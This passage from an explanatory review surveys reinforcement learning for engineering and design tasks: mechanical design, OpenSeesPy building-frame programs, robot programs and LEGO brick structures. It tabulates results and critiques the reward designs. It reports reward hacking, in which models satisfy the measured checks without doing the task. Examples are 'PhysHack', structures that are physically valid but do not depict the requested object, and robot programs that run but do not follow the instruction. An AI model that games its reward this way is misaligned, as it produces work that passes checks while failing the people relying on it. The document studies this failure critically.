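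Reinforcement learning substantially improved the best machine that the model found in a fixed number of attempts. The average machine and the share of valid machines improved on only some tasks. Reinforcement learning also worked better when the model had first learned from Gemini's designs. The model mostly adjusted the positions and supports of a design it already had, and it rarely found a new mechanism. Its outputs also became less varied during training. Zhang and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may improve a model's templates without making it better at design.

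### Rewards for programs that run

*Rethinking Scientific Modeling* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, February 2026) applies reinforcement learning to structural engineering. The model reads a description of a building and writes a program for OpenSeesPy, a Python library that calculates how a frame responds to loads and earthquakes. The main physical check is the frame's fundamental period, the time it takes to sway back and forth once.

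The reward gives up to 0.05 for the format of the answer, up to 0.25 for including the necessary function calls, and up to 0.70 for the result of running the program. A program that runs gets the full 0.70 if its frame's period is within 10% of the reference value, and still gets 70% of that if the period is completely wrong. For example, if the reference period is 0.80 seconds and the other parts get full marks, a frame with a period of 0.86 seconds earns 1.00 and one with a period of 1.60 seconds earns 0.79.

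Jiang and colleagues tested the models on 128 buildings. The table shows how often at least one of five programs ran, and how often at least one also passed the strict engineering test, which checks both the period and compliance with design rules.

| Model | Ran | Passed the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.2% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 54.2% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.2% | 4.7% |
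| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 19.4% | 0.5% |
| The same Qwen model after training | 90.3% | 74.5% |

The improvement is very large, and two other small models improved by similar amounts. But the small models had trained on this kind of task and the commercial ones had not. The exact numbers are also doubtful, because any program that passes the strict test should also pass the period test, yet all three trained models passed the strict test more often (74.5% against 72.8% for Qwen).

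A correct period is also weak evidence that a frame is correct. In the simplest case, the period is 2π√(m/k), where m is the mass and k is the stiffness, so a frame with double the correct mass and stiffness still has the correct period. The work covers simplified two-dimensional frames designed mainly under Chinese earthquake rules, and engineers in this field have already written down most of what a program needs to check.

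The robot programs of Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues, from May 2026, show that a model can still fail at what its reward doesn't measure. Training removed most of the Python errors, but the model solved only 14 of the 80 tasks. The usual method gives the whole program one score, while theirs traces an error to the words that caused it where possible, so that a bad call on one line doesn't count against the rest. They haven't tested how much this finer scoring helped.

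In the robot experiment, the rewards covered grammar, coding style and whether the simulator could run the program. They do not seem to have covered whether the robot did what the instruction asked, which may be why most of the programs that ran to the end did something other than the task. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues list a closer match between instruction and behaviour as future work.

### Sound structures of the wrong thing

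Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Post-Training for LEGO Spatial-Physics Reasoning*, use the name PhysHack for this kind of failure, in which a model learns to build brick structures that obey the physical rules but don't depict the requested object. They found it in models trained on BrickGPT's data. All the training examples were physically valid, but some, such as jars with no body, didn't match their descriptions.

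The next table shows their results for Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters. The first column is the average share of valid bricks. In the next two, the vision-language models Gemma and MiMo rate how well a picture of the structure fits the request. The last measures how close the occupied cells are to those of the target structure. All four run from 0 to 1.

| Training | Valid bricks | Gemma | MiMo | Shape |
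|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| A random 5% of the data | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| The best 5% of the data, by match to the description | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.31 |
| Reinforcement learning with a combined reward | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.35 |

To fix this, Yuan and colleagues first had another vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, rate how well each training example matched its description, and kept the top 5% within each object category. This filtering raised both judges' ratings sharply but lowered the share of valid bricks from 0.93 to 0.86. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that weighted the share of valid bricks and similarity to the target shape equally, which restored the share of valid bricks and kept the higher ratings.

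The shape half of the reward can change which structure scores higher. Suppose one structure has only valid bricks but a shape score of 0.2, and another has 90% valid bricks and a shape score of 0.6. The first scores higher if the reward counts only valid bricks (1.0 to 0.9), but the second scores higher under the combined reward (0.75 to 0.60).

Yuan and colleagues also trained with each half alone, and here the rating comes from Qwen-VL.

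| Reward | Valid bricks | Qwen-VL | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid bricks only | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Half and half | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| Shape only | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

The first row is the clearest evidence for PhysHack, since the model learned to place every brick legally but its structures matched the request poorly. In the last row, training on shape alone unexpectedly gave by far the worst shape score. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the missing physical rules. Training may also have broken down, since a model that exploited the shape reward should at least score well on shape.

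The remedy helped much more with making objects recognisable than with positioning their parts correctly. The two can differ because a judge can recognise a guitar even when all its parts are slightly out of place. Selecting the data left the Qwen model's shape score almost unchanged, and the combined reward raised it only from 0.32 to 0.35. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the shape score fell from 0.33 to 0.32, while MiMo's rating rose from 0.61 to 0.80. Only the smallest model gained clearly on shape, from 0.35 to 0.50.

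The combined reward also needs a target structure for every request. A request like "a medieval castle with four towers" doesn't come with one, and training towards one particular castle would penalise other good ones. A developer could use a vision-language judge instead, as Yuan and colleagues did to select their data. But a judge that works from a picture can miss a beam that stops one cell short of its pillar, and in a world without gravity the physical half of the reward would miss it too. The developer would have to write a check that the beam reaches both pillars, and one for every other requirement that matters.
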